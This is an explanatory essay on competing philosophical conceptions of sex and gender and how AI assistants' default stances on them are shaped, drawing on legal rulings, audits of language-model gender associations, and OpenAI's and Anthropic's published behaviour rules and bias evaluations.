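# Public reason, perfectionism, the harm principle and care ethics on AI assistants' stances on gender

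## The question, and the main conceptions of sex and gender

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is a program that answers questions and carries out tasks in ordinary language. The company that develops an assistant shapes its answers through training text and examples, and through written instructions. This influence is contentious on sex and gender because people disagree, in law, politics and academic philosophy, about what the central words mean. An assistant's default stance is what it says or presupposes on the subject when neither the user nor the business deploying it has given instructions. The ethical questions are whether a developer may build one conception of sex and gender into that default, and what the assistant may say to users who reject that conception.

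Suppose a user asks "What is a woman?" without further context. The answer "an adult human female" expresses the sex-based conception, on which "man" likewise means an adult human male. "Anyone who identifies as a woman" expresses the identity-based conception, on which a person's gender identity determines whether they are a woman. "Someone whom society treats as a woman" expresses the social-position conception, on which being a woman means occupying a certain place in a system of roles and treatment.

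The answer "it depends on the context" contradicts people on both sides, even though it sounds neutral. Cosker-Rowland (2023) points out in *Recent Work on Gender Identity and Gender* that many trans men believe they are men outright, not merely by the standards of some communities. Gender-critical feminists, who hold that womanhood is a matter of sex, also believe that the truth does not vary with local standards. Only a longer answer that reports the disagreement and describes each view avoids giving a verdict.

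### The vocabulary

Most parties to the debate use "sex" to mean the division into female and male by bodily features connected with reproduction, such as chromosomes, sex organs and hormones. A few theorists regard even these categories as social. "Gender" has two common uses. Many feminists use it for the roles and expectations that a society attaches to being female or male. Other writers use it for being a woman, a man or non-binary, and leave open what makes someone one of these.

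The meaning of "gender identity" has changed. Bogardus and Byrne (2024), in *Ashley on Gender Identity*, trace the term to the psychiatrists Stoller and Greenson, who in 1964 defined it as a person's sense of belonging to a particular sex. The World Professional Association for Transgender Health now defines it as a "deeply felt, internal, intrinsic sense" of one's own gender. Most parties would recognise a description of it as a person's sense of themselves as a woman, a man, or something else.

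A transgender, or trans, person is someone whose gender identity does not correspond with the sex registered at birth. The House of Commons Library's *Supreme Court judgment on the meaning of "sex" in the Equality Act* gives a similar definition. "Registered" is useful here because the alternatives are each associated with one side of the debate. Trans writers usually say "assigned at birth" because labelling an infant M or F is an act that opens some opportunities to the child and closes others, as Dembroff and Currah (2022) discussed in a public conversation. Critics prefer "birth sex" or "natal male" because they think a midwife observes a fact.

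Spelling and pronouns raise the same difficulty. In *Is It Morally Wrong for Transwomen to Claim to Be Women?*, Lawford-Smith (2026) writes "transwoman" as one word and refers to such a person as "he". In *Escaping the Natural Attitude About Gender*, Dembroff uses "they" for everybody, including the philosopher the article criticises. An assistant that writes even a few paragraphs on the topic has to make similar choices.

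### The sex-based conception

In *Are Women Adult Human Females?*, Byrne defends the thesis that, in every possible situation, someone is a woman if and only if they are an adult human female. Byrne gives six considerations in its favour and finds one about vocabulary perhaps the most compelling. English has single words for the adult females of many species (doe, sow, hen, mare), and nobody doubts that these are biological terms. Speakers have at least as much use for such a word for their own species, and "woman" is the only candidate.

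Other arguments appeal to particular cases. Geneticists know almost nothing about Mitochondrial Eve, the most recent common ancestor of all living humans in the purely maternal line, except that she was human and had children. Yet people who learn this much readily call her a woman. The journalist Norah Vincent lived for eighteen months disguised as a man, with a man's social life, but did not become a man. Her case counts against the social-position conception but not the identity-based one, because she never identified as a man. Cosker-Rowland draws a different conclusion from her case, that moral reasons for treating somebody as a man do not make that person a man, since people had good moral reasons to treat Vincent as a man during the disguise even though she was not one.

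Lawford-Smith also argues on political grounds that feminism needs a constituency that is not arbitrary and whose members' shared situation explains why they need advocates. Much of the injustice that feminists have fought fell on people because they were female, so she concludes that "female" marks out that constituency better than rival conceptions, unless someone can show a better alternative.

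The best-known objection appeals to how people speak. Dembroff observes that newspapers, laws and schools often use "woman" in ways that include trans women, and that whole communities do so consistently. We would expect this pattern if the word had several related meanings, or a meaning that varies with context, and Dembroff accuses Byrne of selecting the examples that fit his view. Byrne accepts that usage varies but denies that this settles the matter, because speakers with a mistaken belief about what women are can misapply the word systematically.

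The two therefore disagree about what counts as evidence, so more examples of usage will not resolve the disagreement. They also disagree about how most people speak. Lawford-Smith thinks most people use "woman" for adult human females. Barnes, whom Dembroff quotes, doubts that "ordinary speakers" share one meaning and suspects that teenagers mean something different from their grandparents.

Intersex conditions, in which sex characteristics do not develop in the typical female or male pattern, raise a further objection. The philosopher Stoljar argued in 1995 that "woman" cannot refer to all and only female humans if some people are sexually indeterminate. Byrne answers by imagining a condition more extreme than any real one, in which people are born without sex chromosomes, ovaries or testes but look and behave like females and grow up as girls. Byrne argues that if these people are women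 because of their bodies, "woman" is still a biological category, only a slightly more complicated one. If they are not women, others should still treat them as women in nearly every setting, because a person can rightly be treated as a woman without being one.

This reply keeps the category biological but makes the definition somewhat less precise, and Byrne concedes that a close approximation would be enough. *Trans Women, Cis Women, Alien Women, and Robot Women Are Women* (2023) challenges another part of the definition with counterexamples meant to show that women need not be human.

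Trans people are the case that matters most in practice. Stoljar and Saul argue that the sex-based definition is false because trans women are women and at least some of them are not female. Byrne replies that the first premise, that trans women are women, is the very point in dispute, and that feminist philosophers have divided over it. His reply shows that the premise needs an argument, but not that it is false. Heartsilver (2021), in *Deflating Byrne's "Are Women Adult Human Females?"*, contends that nothing in Byrne's case gives a reason to doubt it.

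### The identity-based conception

Bettcher and other philosophers have defended the view that gender identity determines gender, or something close to it. One argument, based on consent, is that if a person is a woman only when she identifies as one, nobody can correctly place her in a gender she does not accept. The view also matches the practice of many trans communities, which classify people by the identities they express.

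The best-known difficulty with defining a woman by gender identity is circularity, which Jenkins set out in 2018. If a female gender identity is a sense of oneself as a woman, and a woman is someone with a female gender identity, the definitions don't explain either term to someone who understands neither.

Defenders have tried to break the circle by giving gender identity some independent content. Bettcher takes it to be the gender a person would sincerely state when asked. Jenkins describes it as something like an internal map that guides a person through the norms that apply to women or to men. Cosker-Rowland (2024), in *Gender identity*, proposes that a woman's gender identity is her sense that it is fitting, or at least not unfitting, for people to treat her as a woman, for instance by calling her "she" or grouping her with other women.

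Each proposal has problems. Bettcher's account is hard to reconcile with some trans women's reports that they were women long before they were disposed to say so. Andler objected that Jenkins's map leaves out some of the trans people it should include. Cosker-Rowland's version handles both cases, but it assumes that one can identify the practice of treating someone as a woman before settling who the women are. A defender can point to existing social practice, but in most places that practice sorts people by perceived sex, so the identity-based definition takes part of its content from the classification it is supposed to replace. This dependence doesn't refute the definition, because a word can keep its associations from an old practice while acquiring a new rule for whom it applies to.

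Writing from a position sympathetic to trans people, Howard and Laskowski (2026) argue in *Gender Unrealism* that identifying as a woman is not enough to make someone a woman. If it were, someone who did so for tactical reasons would be a woman, which they find implausible. They argue that sincerity must matter, and that it depends on a person's reasons for identifying as they do. They conclude that a person belongs to the gender they want to belong to for its own sake.

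Barnes raises a problem for the identity-based conception. Some severely cognitively disabled people cannot form a gender identity, because they have little or no language and no grasp of gendered norms. The conception implies that they are neither women nor men, yet disabled women suffer forced sterilisation and sexual violence more often than disabled men do. Cosker-Rowland suggests a possible reply, that the fact that others take these people to be women is enough to explain the violence. The sex-based conception does not face this problem, just as the identity-based conception has no difficulty counting trans women as women.

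Some trans philosophers doubt that the concept of gender identity deserves this much theory. Hernandez and Bell (2025), in *Much Ado About Nothing*, trace the term to 1960s sexologists who were not trans, and to the medical gatekeeping that followed. Trans people, they argue, mostly use it to explain themselves to outsiders and to obtain legal rights and medical care. They favour a deflationary view, on which a person's gender identity is just the gender they identify as, with no deeper inner fact for metaphysicians to analyse. In their account, trans people's genders are grounded in the practice of trans communities, and their rights in being human. A developer that, in order to respect trans people, built its assistant to treat gender identity as a deeply felt inner essence would also be taking sides in a dispute among trans people.

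### The social-position conception

Haslanger gave the most influential account of this kind in 2000. On this account, a woman is someone whom her society systematically subordinates because people see or imagine in her body the signs of a female's role in reproduction. Philosophers call Haslanger's project ameliorative because she sought the concept that would best serve a purpose, in this case understanding and ending the oppression of women, rather than the one English speakers already use. The account's strength is that it makes the injustice central and explains what very different women have in common.

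The definition excludes a trans woman if those around her do not take her to be female, and includes a trans man if those around him do, against his own understanding of himself. Jenkins argued in 2016 that this result is unjust as well as inaccurate, and that a feminist concept should not produce it. The definition also implies that a woman whom nobody subordinates is not a woman, and that a society which abolished sexist oppression would contain no women, even though it would still contain adult human females.

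Barnes proposes reading Haslanger's theory as an explanation of why people experience gender as they do, without its claim about who counts as a woman. Read this way, the theory avoids the counterexamples but no longer answers the user's question.

### Several legitimate meanings

Other philosophers conclude that it was a mistake to look for one meaning. Ásta and Dembroff think a person's gender is relative to a context and depends on how people in that context treat one another. Ásta's example is a programmer who counts as a man among colleagues, as neither a man nor a woman in bars after work, and as a woman at a grandmother's house, where the family expects the women to help. Jenkins proposed in 2016 that "woman" should have two senses, one for social class and one for identity, and that speakers should mainly use the second.

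These views fit the variety of usage better than any single definition does, but they make it hard to understand what people are arguing about. In 2021 Sajid Javid, then the British health secretary, said that only women have cervixes. If "woman" is relative to a standard, the statement is true by the standard that dominates in Britain and false by the standard of a trans support group, and there is nothing left to dispute. The people who quarrelled over it believed they disagreed, so the theory implies that they were all badly mistaken about their own dispute.

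A different worry about Jenkins's version is that speakers would come to see somebody who is a woman in both senses as more of a woman than somebody who is a woman in only one. A developer who says that "woman" has several correct meanings is taking a further philosophical position, which has its own opponents, whereas nearly everyone can accept that people use the word in several ways.

### Empirical, conceptual and normative claims

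Arguments about sex and gender often mix three kinds of claim. Empirical claims concern how things are, such as whether a person's body produces eggs, sperm or neither, or how an intersex condition develops. Conceptual claims concern what a word means or ought to mean. Normative claims concern how people should act, including who may use which changing room and which pronoun a colleague should use.

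Empirical facts constrain how "woman" can be defined but do not determine the definition. For example, women with Turner syndrome can have only one X chromosome, which refutes the definition of a woman as a person with two X chromosomes. Byrne rejects that definition partly for this reason. Byrne's own definition does not mention chromosomes, so the example does not refute it. Similarly, the fact that a society has long sorted people by sex does not show that it must keep using the word "woman" for one of the resulting groups.

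Inferring how to treat people from an account of what women and men are is just as uncertain, and writers on opposite sides agree about this. Byrne says that only a pedant would turn the people with the invented intersex condition away from a space marked for women, even if they are not women. Lawford-Smith thinks that trans women say something false when they claim to be women, but insists that this does not make the claim morally wrong, since kind lies are false too, and argues separately for the moral conclusion. Ásta and Dembroff hold that people should classify trans men as men even in contexts where, by their own theory, trans men are not men. Howard and Laskowski distinguish a claim about what makes someone a woman from a claim about how others should treat her, and find the second easier to accept.

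Ameliorative theories are a partial exception, because Haslanger and Jenkins choose a definition for its moral and political effects. But they make that choice openly, and a reader who rejects their aims has no reason to adopt their definition. So an assistant's answer to "What is a woman?" does not also answer "Who may use this refuge?", even if the user expects it to.

### What the law says

Legislatures and courts have to settle what words like "sex" and "woman" mean in law because legal consequences depend on them. In April 2025 the Supreme Court of the United Kingdom held that "sex", "man" and "woman" in the Equality Act 2010, Britain's main anti-discrimination statute, refer to sex at birth. The UK Supreme Court's *Press Summary of For Women Scotland Ltd v The Scottish Ministers* (2025) describes the issue as one of statutory interpretation, so the ruling settles what the Act means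 but not the philosophical question of what a woman is. A gender recognition certificate, which a trans person can obtain under a separate Act of 2004, does not change that person's sex for the purposes of the Equality Act. Doughty Street Chambers' *Supreme Court rules on the definition of 'sex' under the Equality Act* (2025) notes that trans people are still protected under the separate heading of "gender reassignment".

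| Jurisdiction and purpose | How officials or courts settle a person's sex |
|---|---|
| Great Britain, Equality Act 2010, since April 2025 | By sex at birth, with or without a gender recognition certificate |
| New York City, birth certificates, as of 2022 | Parents receive a certificate marked M or F; the person can later change it to M, F or X without a medical affidavit |
| US states, driving licences | Licensing agencies were the earliest to allow changes and to stop requiring surgery |
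| US appeal courts, marriage cases before same-sex marriage became legal | By sex assigned at birth, even for people who had changed all their documents |

The American entries come from the conversation between Dembroff and Currah. Currah, a political theorist, at first looked for one principle behind these differences but gave up. The sex marker on a driving licence is meant to help police identify the driver, and an M that contradicts the driver's appearance doesn't help. Marriage law, however, used sex to decide who could marry whom. One agency could therefore classify a person as female while another in the same country classified the same person as male. An assistant that tells a user how "the law" defines a woman will mislead the user unless it names the place and the purpose. Whether trans people have a right to change such markers is a separate question.

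The British equality regulator's revised code of practice on services came into force on 5 August 2026. Under the code, a service counts as single-sex only if it is used according to birth sex, and leaving a trans person with no service at all is very unlikely to be proportionate (Fox, *Single-sex spaces code comes in force more than year after Supreme Court*, 2026). The code creates no new legal obligations, but courts can take it into account (Mondaq, *The New EHRC Code Of Practice For Service Providers*, 2026). The Good Law Project, a campaign group, is backing a legal challenge to it (GCN, *UK guidance on single-sex spaces takes effect prompting legal challenge*, 2026).

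### Three rules and four frameworks

A developer that wants to control its assistant's default stance could choose among three rules. Under the sex-based rule, the assistant treats the sex-based conception as settled. When asked what a woman is, it replies "an adult human female" and reasons from that definition in later answers. Under the identity-based rule, it treats the identity-based conception as settled and replies that a woman is anyone who identifies as one. Under the report-the-dispute rule, it describes the disagreement without taking a side.

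The report-the-dispute rule is the hardest to apply consistently. A user who wants help writing a letter about a trans colleague needs a pronoun, and a survey of the literature will not settle which one to use. Whoever writes the rule must also specify how to handle such cases, and that choice will rest on a normative judgement even if the rule contains no definition. How assistants currently behave is an empirical question.

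Four ethical frameworks offer ways to judge these rules. Public reason, developed by the political philosopher John Rawls, requires that basic political decisions be justified by reasons that all reasonable citizens could accept. Perfectionism holds that some ways of living are objectively better than others and that institutions may promote them. The harm principle, which John Stuart Mill defended in the nineteenth century, permits society to interfere with a person's liberty only to prevent harm to others. Care ethics places moral weight on attending and responding to the needs of particular people in relationships of dependence.

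## What assistants now say about gender, and the rules their developers set

Whichever of the three rules a developer adopts, its model will already handle gendered words in some way. These patterns have several sources and can form without anyone at the company deciding anything about gender.

### How a conception of gender enters a model

Every assistant runs on a language model, a program trained to predict the next word using a very large body of books, news articles, web pages and forum posts. The model learns the patterns of that text, so if most sentences about pregnancy in it contain the word "woman", the model will give "woman" a high probability in new sentences about pregnancy.

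The developer then adjusts the model through fine-tuning. In one common method, people or other AI models rate sample answers, and further training makes highly rated kinds of answer more likely. Raters bring their own views, so one may rate an answer higher for using "assigned female at birth" because they consider the phrase courteous, while another may rate it lower because they consider the phrase jargon. *Gender Trouble in Language Models* (Hafner, Valdivia and Rocher, 2025) suggests that paid raters might strengthen whatever understanding of gender they hold, but it does not test this. Using an AI model as the rater does not remove the problem, because that model also learned from human text and follows instructions that somebody wrote.

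Developers write general rules for their models' behaviour and train the models to follow them. A business that builds a product on a model can add its own instructions, which its customers usually do not see. A helpline for trans teenagers and a campaign for single-sex sports could use the same model and instruct it very differently.

Suppose a user writes, "My colleague Sam has just come out as a trans woman. Draft an email telling the team." The draft will call Sam "she", "he" or "they", or avoid pronouns. If the developer has written no rule and given its raters no guidance, patterns in the training text and the raters' preferences will set the assistant's default stance.

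A developer may be less answerable for an inherited default than for one it wrote down, since people generally judge installing a bias more harshly than overlooking one. That excuse weakens once somebody has measured the default, because the developer is then choosing to leave it in place.

### Which gender words models predict

Hafner and colleagues measured part of this inheritance in 16 openly available models, ranging from about 60 million to about 70 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training). These were pre-trained models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3.1, not the finished assistants that people now use. The researchers gave each model the beginning of an English sentence, such as "The person who has testosterone is", and recorded the probability it assigned to each of seven endings: "a man", "a woman", "transgender", "nonbinary", "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit".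 The sentences covered ten sex characteristics, five typically male and five typically female.

The probability of any particular ending is small, so the researchers compared probabilities by their ratio and took the logarithm. Their sex–gender ratio for a given ending is

log P(ending | female characteristic) − log P(ending | matching male characteristic).

A result of zero means the ending is equally probable in both sentences. A positive result means it is more probable after the female characteristic, and a negative result means it is more probable after the male one. The following invented figures illustrate this using natural logarithms.

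| Ending | Probability after "testosterone" | Probability after "estrogen" | Log ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| a man | 0.06 | 0.02 | log(0.02 / 0.06) = −1.10 |
| a woman | 0.01 | 0.04 | log(0.04 / 0.01) = +1.39 |
| nonbinary | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | log(0.0002 / 0.0001) = +0.69 |

In the real results, "a man" was mostly more probable after male characteristics and "a woman" after female ones. The largest Llama model and Mixtral, from the French company Mistral, ranked the conventional ending highest for all ten characteristics. Every model ranked either "a man" or "a woman" highest for each characteristic.

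The researchers also calculated a combined score for each model, comparing the conventional ending with the six others. The smallest model scored 0.42 and Mixtral scored 3.22. Larger models generally scored higher (a rank correlation of 0.89, where 1 would mean that a larger model always did). The researchers conclude that larger models tie gender more tightly to sex.

The combined score overstates the evidence for that conclusion because it also reflects how rare the other words are. In the invented example, "a man" is 6 times as probable as "a woman" after "testosterone", but 600 times as probable as "nonbinary". Most of the second gap comes from the rarity of the word "nonbinary" in texts, and would remain even if the model's predictions did not depend on sex characteristics. The sex–gender ratio avoids this problem by comparing the same word in two sentences. On that measure too, the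 link between "a man" and male characteristics was more consistent in larger models, which still supports the conclusion, but with narrower evidence.

It is harder to say which conception of gender the models have learned. Most people who have a uterus identify as women, so a model that had learned the identity-based conception perfectly would also predict "a woman" after "The person who has a uterus is". To tell the conceptions apart, a researcher would need sentences in which sex and identity differ, such as "Alex, who has a uterus and identifies as a man, is".

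Hafner and colleagues regard the link itself as harmful. They draw on the philosopher Judith Butler, who argues that language helps create the categories of sex and gender and so limits which lives people can imagine. They add that tying womanhood to the capacity to conceive also harms women who are not trans and cannot or do not want to become pregnant. Someone who holds the sex-based conception would reply that the link is accurate and that "adult human female" does not require fertility. The audit starts from one side of the dispute, so its measurements are more useful to readers on other sides than its terms "conflation" and "erasure".

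Two of its findings depend less on that starting point. The researchers compared the gender terms with 47 unrelated nouns, including "windscreen" and "courthouse". Mixtral consistently gave "genderqueer", "genderfluid" and "two-spirit" a lower probability than the median for these nouns. No conception of gender implies that an unrelated noun is more likely to describe a person with testosterone than these terms are, so this looks like a gap in what the model had learned.

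The models' predictions also shifted towards mental rather than physical illnesses when given sentences such as "The person who is transgender has", compared with the same sentence about a man. The test covered 40 mental and 70 physical conditions. The researchers did not compare the results with medical data, so some of the shift may reflect real differences in diagnosis. Other parts look spurious, such as GPT-2's lower probability of coronavirus for trans people. The researchers warn that a medical tool built on such a model could mistake a trans patient's physical illness for a mental one, but they did not test one.

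### Whose usage counts as "correct"

People often ask assistants to correct their writing. *Do language models practice what they preach?* (Watson, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tests whether politics affects this seemingly apolitical task. It examines two proposed reforms to English. One replaces gendered nouns such as "congressman" and "congresswoman" with neutral ones such as "congressperson". The other uses "they" for a single named person.

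For each sentence, the researchers calculated the neutral word's share of the total probability. If a model gives "they" a probability of 0.02, "she" 0.10 and "he" 0.08, the share for "they" is 0.02 / 0.20, or 10%. They then put different instructions before the sentence. Some asked for "correct" or "natural" language, some asked the model to sound progressive or conservative, and some described an attitude, such as wanting to avoid misgendering anyone or to respect traditional values. The researchers wanted to know which political instruction produced shares closest to those for "correct" and "natural".

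When asked for correct language, the models rarely used the pronoun "they" for a named person, much as when they were asked to sound conservative. For nouns such as "congressperson", the results under the political labels were mixed, perhaps because those words are already widely accepted. When the researchers replaced the labels with the attitudes, the responses to the "correct" prompts were closer to the conservative side in almost every case.

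Part of this last result comes from the choice of comparison. "Avoid misgendering anyone" is almost a direct instruction to use neutral words, and it raised their share so much that ordinary requests were bound to look conservative by comparison. The researchers acknowledge that they wrote these attitude prompts partly from their own intuition. Their pronoun result is firmer, although it can be explained without any political leaning in the model. "They" for a named individual is less common in the training text than "he" or "she", and a model asked for natural language will favour common forms. The political effect can still be the same, because a non-binary writer whose editing tool changes "they" to "she" receives a judgement on a disputed usage that looks like a grammar correction.

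The second experiment varied how much the prompt drew attention to the choice of words. Of the changes tested, adding a note that Hayden, the person in the sentence, uses they/them pronouns had the largest effect on pronouns in all nine models. Just listing the available nouns tended to increase use of the neutral one. A model's default therefore matters most when the user gives no guidance, and a short instruction can outweigh it.

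All nine models in the study are now old. They include OpenAI's GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 models and Llama models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. The study covers English in an American setting. Its results show how an assistant can take a stance when answering seemingly neutral requests, but they are a poor guide to how often current assistants do so.

### An audit of current assistants

A newer audit examined products that people use, although its method is looser. *Revealed* (Parsons, 2026) reports an investigation by QueerAF, a campaigning British LGBTQIA+ news outlet, and the trans researcher Chloe Turner. They put 168 questions to each of Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT. They drew the questions and themes from a survey of QueerAF's readers, on subjects including history, safety, healthcare, politics and personal experience. They found at least one legal or medical term in 94% of the 504 answers.

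For example, when asked why some people are transgender, all three assistants described a combination of biological, psychological or developmental, and in some cases social, factors. Other answers cited the Equality Act, the Supreme Court's 2025 ruling or the Cass Review, an official review of youth gender services in England. Parsons argues that the assistants repeat the habits of the British media and miss a shift towards seeing trans people as one part of human diversity. Turner calls the result a "neutral middle" but argues that it is not neutral, because it treats trans lives as something for courts and clinics to judge.

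The 94% figure cannot support all of this. An answer needs only one legal or medical term to count, and an answer about healthcare or policy could hardly avoid using one. A question about why some people are trans is about causes, so it invites a scientific answer. Without a comparison, such as answers about women, Muslims or disabled people in Britain, it is hard to tell whether 94% is unusual. Readers of a campaigning outlet also ask different questions from the general public.

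Turner's criticism has force even without the figure. An assistant following the report-the-dispute rule must choose whose accounts to report. If it relies on court judgments, official reviews and clinical bodies, every sentence can be accurate and the answer can still leave out how trans people describe themselves. Hernandez and Bell complain that sexologists and medical gatekeepers shaped the concept of gender identity, which gives some trans readers another reason to object to a clinical account.

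A gender-critical auditor could apply the same method and count different things, such as how often an assistant writes "assigned at birth" or presupposes that everyone has a gender identity. Such an auditor might also object to ChatGPT's answer to the question about causes, which added that being transgender is generally understood not to be something a person is "talked into". People who think social influence explains some young people's trans identification dispute that. The same answers could fail both audits, so a count of suspect words shows a lean only if the auditor has first described what a neutral answer would look like.

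### OpenAI's written rules

The companies' published rules show what they intend, which may differ from what their models do. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 version) sets out how the company wants its models to behave. It tells them not to pursue an agenda of their own and, by default, to take an objective point of view. On factual questions, such as whether the Earth is flat, the assistant should follow the evidence. On moral questions, such as whether euthanasia should be legal, it should generally set out the relevant laws, norms and perspectives without taking a stance. OpenAI makes an exception for grave violations of human rights, so the assistant should say plainly that slavery and genocide are wrong.

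"What is a woman?" fits none of these categories well. Byrne treats it much like a factual question, while Haslanger thinks the answer depends partly on moral and political aims. Some people on each side also regard the other side's answer as a denial of basic rights, which would bring the question near the exception. Somebody has to decide which kind of question it is before a model can apply the rule, and the two sides already disagree about that.

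If the question counts as contested, OpenAI wants the assistant to give the strongest arguments for each significant view, and to give more attention to views that are more widely accepted and better supported by evidence. This is close to the report-the-dispute rule. However, OpenAI does not specify in this rule whose acceptance counts, and acceptance may differ greatly among philosophers, doctors, trans people and the general public.

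OpenAI also rules out refusing to discuss a polarising topic, which it regards as an agenda because refusal favours the status quo. If asked, the assistant should argue for almost any point on a spectrum of opinion. A user could therefore ask for the best case for the sex-based conception, and then for the best case against it.

In one of the document's examples, a user asks whether it would be acceptable to misgender one person to stop a nuclear war, and demands a one-word answer. OpenAI approves the reply "Yes" and lists both "No" and a long answer about the complexity of the issue as violations. The example guards against an assistant that treats the norm against misgendering as absolute, and so leans the opposite way from the models in the two academic audits. It settles very little else, because people can agree that nuclear war is worse whether they think misgendering is a serious wrong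 or no wrong at all.

Another rule requires the assistant to treat people fairly, without favouring anyone on the basis of demographic details or protected traits. For example, it should give the same mathematical proof the same mark whether the student is called Mike or Maria. The assistant can treat women and men fairly in this way without a theory of what makes someone a woman or a man.

Businesses that build on OpenAI's models can override the objective default. (OpenAI calls these businesses "developers", but this report uses that word for the companies that make assistants.) In OpenAI's example, a business tells the assistant to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the assistant says no and argues against it. The same permission seems to let a business impose the sex-based rule or the identity-based rule on its own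 product. OpenAI acknowledges that users may not know the default has been changed, and relies on separate usage policies to deal with some forms of deliberate deception. It is stricter about ChatGPT, where outside customisation must not introduce biases or omissions that could stop users from forming informed opinions.

Users can also change the default, but only by asking explicitly. A user who asks for an essay from one perspective should get it. If a user just mentions being a gender-critical feminist or trans, the assistant may acknowledge that perspective but should not alter its account of the facts to please them.

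OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) gives a reason for this restraint. If the company trained models to decide which instructions to obey based on its own view of what is good for society, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". It would rather protect people's autonomy and intellectual freedom. This reason is directly about which instructions a model should follow, but it extends naturally to how a model should define "woman". A company that does not want to judge which requests serve the public good has a similar reason not to decide for hundreds of millions of users what a woman is.

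This reason for declining to settle contested questions has a limit, because OpenAI must still decide which questions are contested. It has already decided that euthanasia is an open question and slavery is not. The company partly concedes this limit when it says that what counts as "helpful and safe" depends on value judgements. On sex and gender, the parties also disagree about which questions are contested.

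OpenAI has since revised the document. Its *Model Release Notes* describe an update of 18 August 2026 that, among other changes, clarifies how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters because questions about gender often contain a disputed premise. One user might ask, "Why do some men think they are women?" Another might ask, "Why do some people deny that trans women are women?" Each question assumes an answer to the philosophical question, so an assistant that corrects only one of them takes a side.

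### Anthropic's constitution

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published its own governing document, called a constitution, in January 2026. The constitution relies less on fixed rules than OpenAI's document does and more on describing the judgement Claude should exercise, but it takes a similar position on contested questions. It compares Claude's role to that of a judge, mediator or civil servant, who serves people across deep moral and political divides. By default, Claude should give balanced information, prefer neutral to loaded terms, and not volunteer opinions on divisive issues. If asked for its view, Claude may decline to share it while acknowledging that it has one.

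Anthropic asks for this reticence mainly on questions where reasonable, informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous, and gives the ethics of abortion as an example. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if the answer is unwelcome. On gender, this would require Claude to speak plainly about chromosomes or what the Equality Act means, but to be reticent about what makes someone a woman.

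The instruction to use neutral terms is harder to follow on gender than on abortion or taxation. Most common terms for a person's sex at birth are associated with one side of the debate or the other, and "registered" is a compromise few people use in conversation. Where no neutral term exists, a model can use the user's word, but then its bias changes from user to user. It can also explain its choice, but that becomes tiresome in a short answer.

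### How developers test themselves

Anthropic tests whether Claude treats political sides equally by giving it pairs of prompts that set the same task from opposing positions. A grader then compares the two answers. On gender, one prompt might call for a persuasive essay arguing that women are adult human females, and the other for a persuasive essay arguing that gender identity makes someone a woman. If Claude writes three confident pages for one side and a short, heavily qualified paragraph for the other, it fails the pair, even if each answer looks acceptable alone. The method's main advantage over counting words in single answers is that the auditor does not need to know what a perfectly neutral essay would look like.

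In *Measuring political bias in Claude*, published in November 2025, Anthropic reported even-handedness scores of 94% for its own Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for OpenAI's GPT-5, and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. All three companies have since released newer models, so these scores are not a ranking of today's assistants.

A high score also shows little about a model's default stance, because the test measures whether the model helps both sides equally when they ask. A model could write two excellent essays on request and still answer "What is a woman?" with one side's definition when nobody specifies a side. Both essays could also use one side's vocabulary, describing everyone as "assigned" a sex or trans women as "males", and a grader comparing length, tone and quality might not notice.

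The grader was a Claude model. If Claude has learned to treat one side's terms as ordinary and the other's as loaded, it may fail to penalize the same imbalance in the answers it grades. Anthropic also chose the topics, wrote the prompts and decided what counted as even-handed, while its own product was one of those tested. None of this shows that the scores are wrong, and Anthropic released the test so that others could run it with different graders and prompts. Independent results on pairs written jointly by gender-critical and trans-inclusive philosophers would be better evidence on this subject than an average over many political topics.

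OpenAI instead tests how well its models follow its own Model Spec, using scenarios presented in *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026). OpenAI says its models do not yet fully comply, because training can lag behind the rules, teach unintended behaviour or miss unusual cases. It reports broad improvement over time, but notes that older models look slightly worse because the tests hold them to newer policies. The tests use only a few examples for each rule, so a good overall result on objectivity may hide a poor one on gender. Even perfect compliance would show only that the models do what OpenAI intends, not whether a private company may set such a rule for its users or which rule it should set.

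## Whether principles written for the state bind a private developer

Newspapers and churches may take a side on what a woman is. A defender of AI companies can ask why a developer may not do the same, since philosophers wrote many of their principles about neutrality with governments in mind. This objection is strongest against public reason, because Rawls stated whom it binds. Mill's harm principle applies more easily to private bodies, because he worried about social pressure as well as law.

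### Whom public reason addresses

In *The Idea of Public Reason Revisited*, Rawls (1997) applies the demand for generally acceptable reasons only to certain subjects and speakers. The subjects are constitutional essentials, such as which political rights and liberties a constitution should contain, and matters of basic justice, including basic economic and social questions that a constitution leaves open. The speakers are judges, legislators, other government officials, candidates for office, and their campaign managers.

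Other citizens have a related duty to think about fundamental questions as if they were legislators, and to hold officials to the same standard. Rawls considers this a moral duty, not a legal one, because a legal duty would be incompatible with freedom of speech.

Rawls does not apply public reason to churches, universities, scientific societies and other associations, which belong to what he calls the background culture. He also exempts "media of any kind", including newspapers and television. His reasons are freedom of thought, speech and association, and the need for open discussion outside the political forum. If a church could teach only what atheists might accept, it could not teach its religion. A government minister who proposes a legal definition of "woman" that affects people's basic rights therefore owes citizens a public justification, but a bishop or columnist who attacks the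 proposal does not.

This division rests on Rawls's idea of the basic structure, the arrangement of a society's main institutions into a single system of cooperation. People are born into this system and leave it only when they die, and its laws bind them whether or not they agree. Principles of justice apply directly to the basic structure but not to the internal life of the associations within it. Rawls points out, for example, that Catholics need not elect their bishops, and he counts business firms among these associations.

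Principles of justice still constrain associations from outside. The law may not treat heresy as a crime, members must be free to leave, and no association may violate its members' rights as citizens. Rawls writes that if the private sphere is supposed to be a space exempt from justice, "there is no such thing". A law could therefore forbid a developer from refusing accounts to trans people, or to people who hold the sex-based conception, even if the developer owes nobody a public justification of its definitions.

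### The newspaper comparison

A newspaper editor takes a side by telling reporters to call trans women either "she" or "he". Few people think that, in either case, the newspaper owes its readers a justification they could all accept. Its owners and staff are using their freedom of speech and association, and a reader who dislikes the result can buy another paper. On this argument, a developer may build either the sex-based or the identity-based conception into its assistant, because a user who objects can switch to a different one within minutes.

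The argument also supports letting small developers build assistants that take a position. If every assistant had to be neutral, a Catholic diocese could not offer one that answers from Catholic teaching, and a charity for trans people could not offer one that treats its users' identities as settled.

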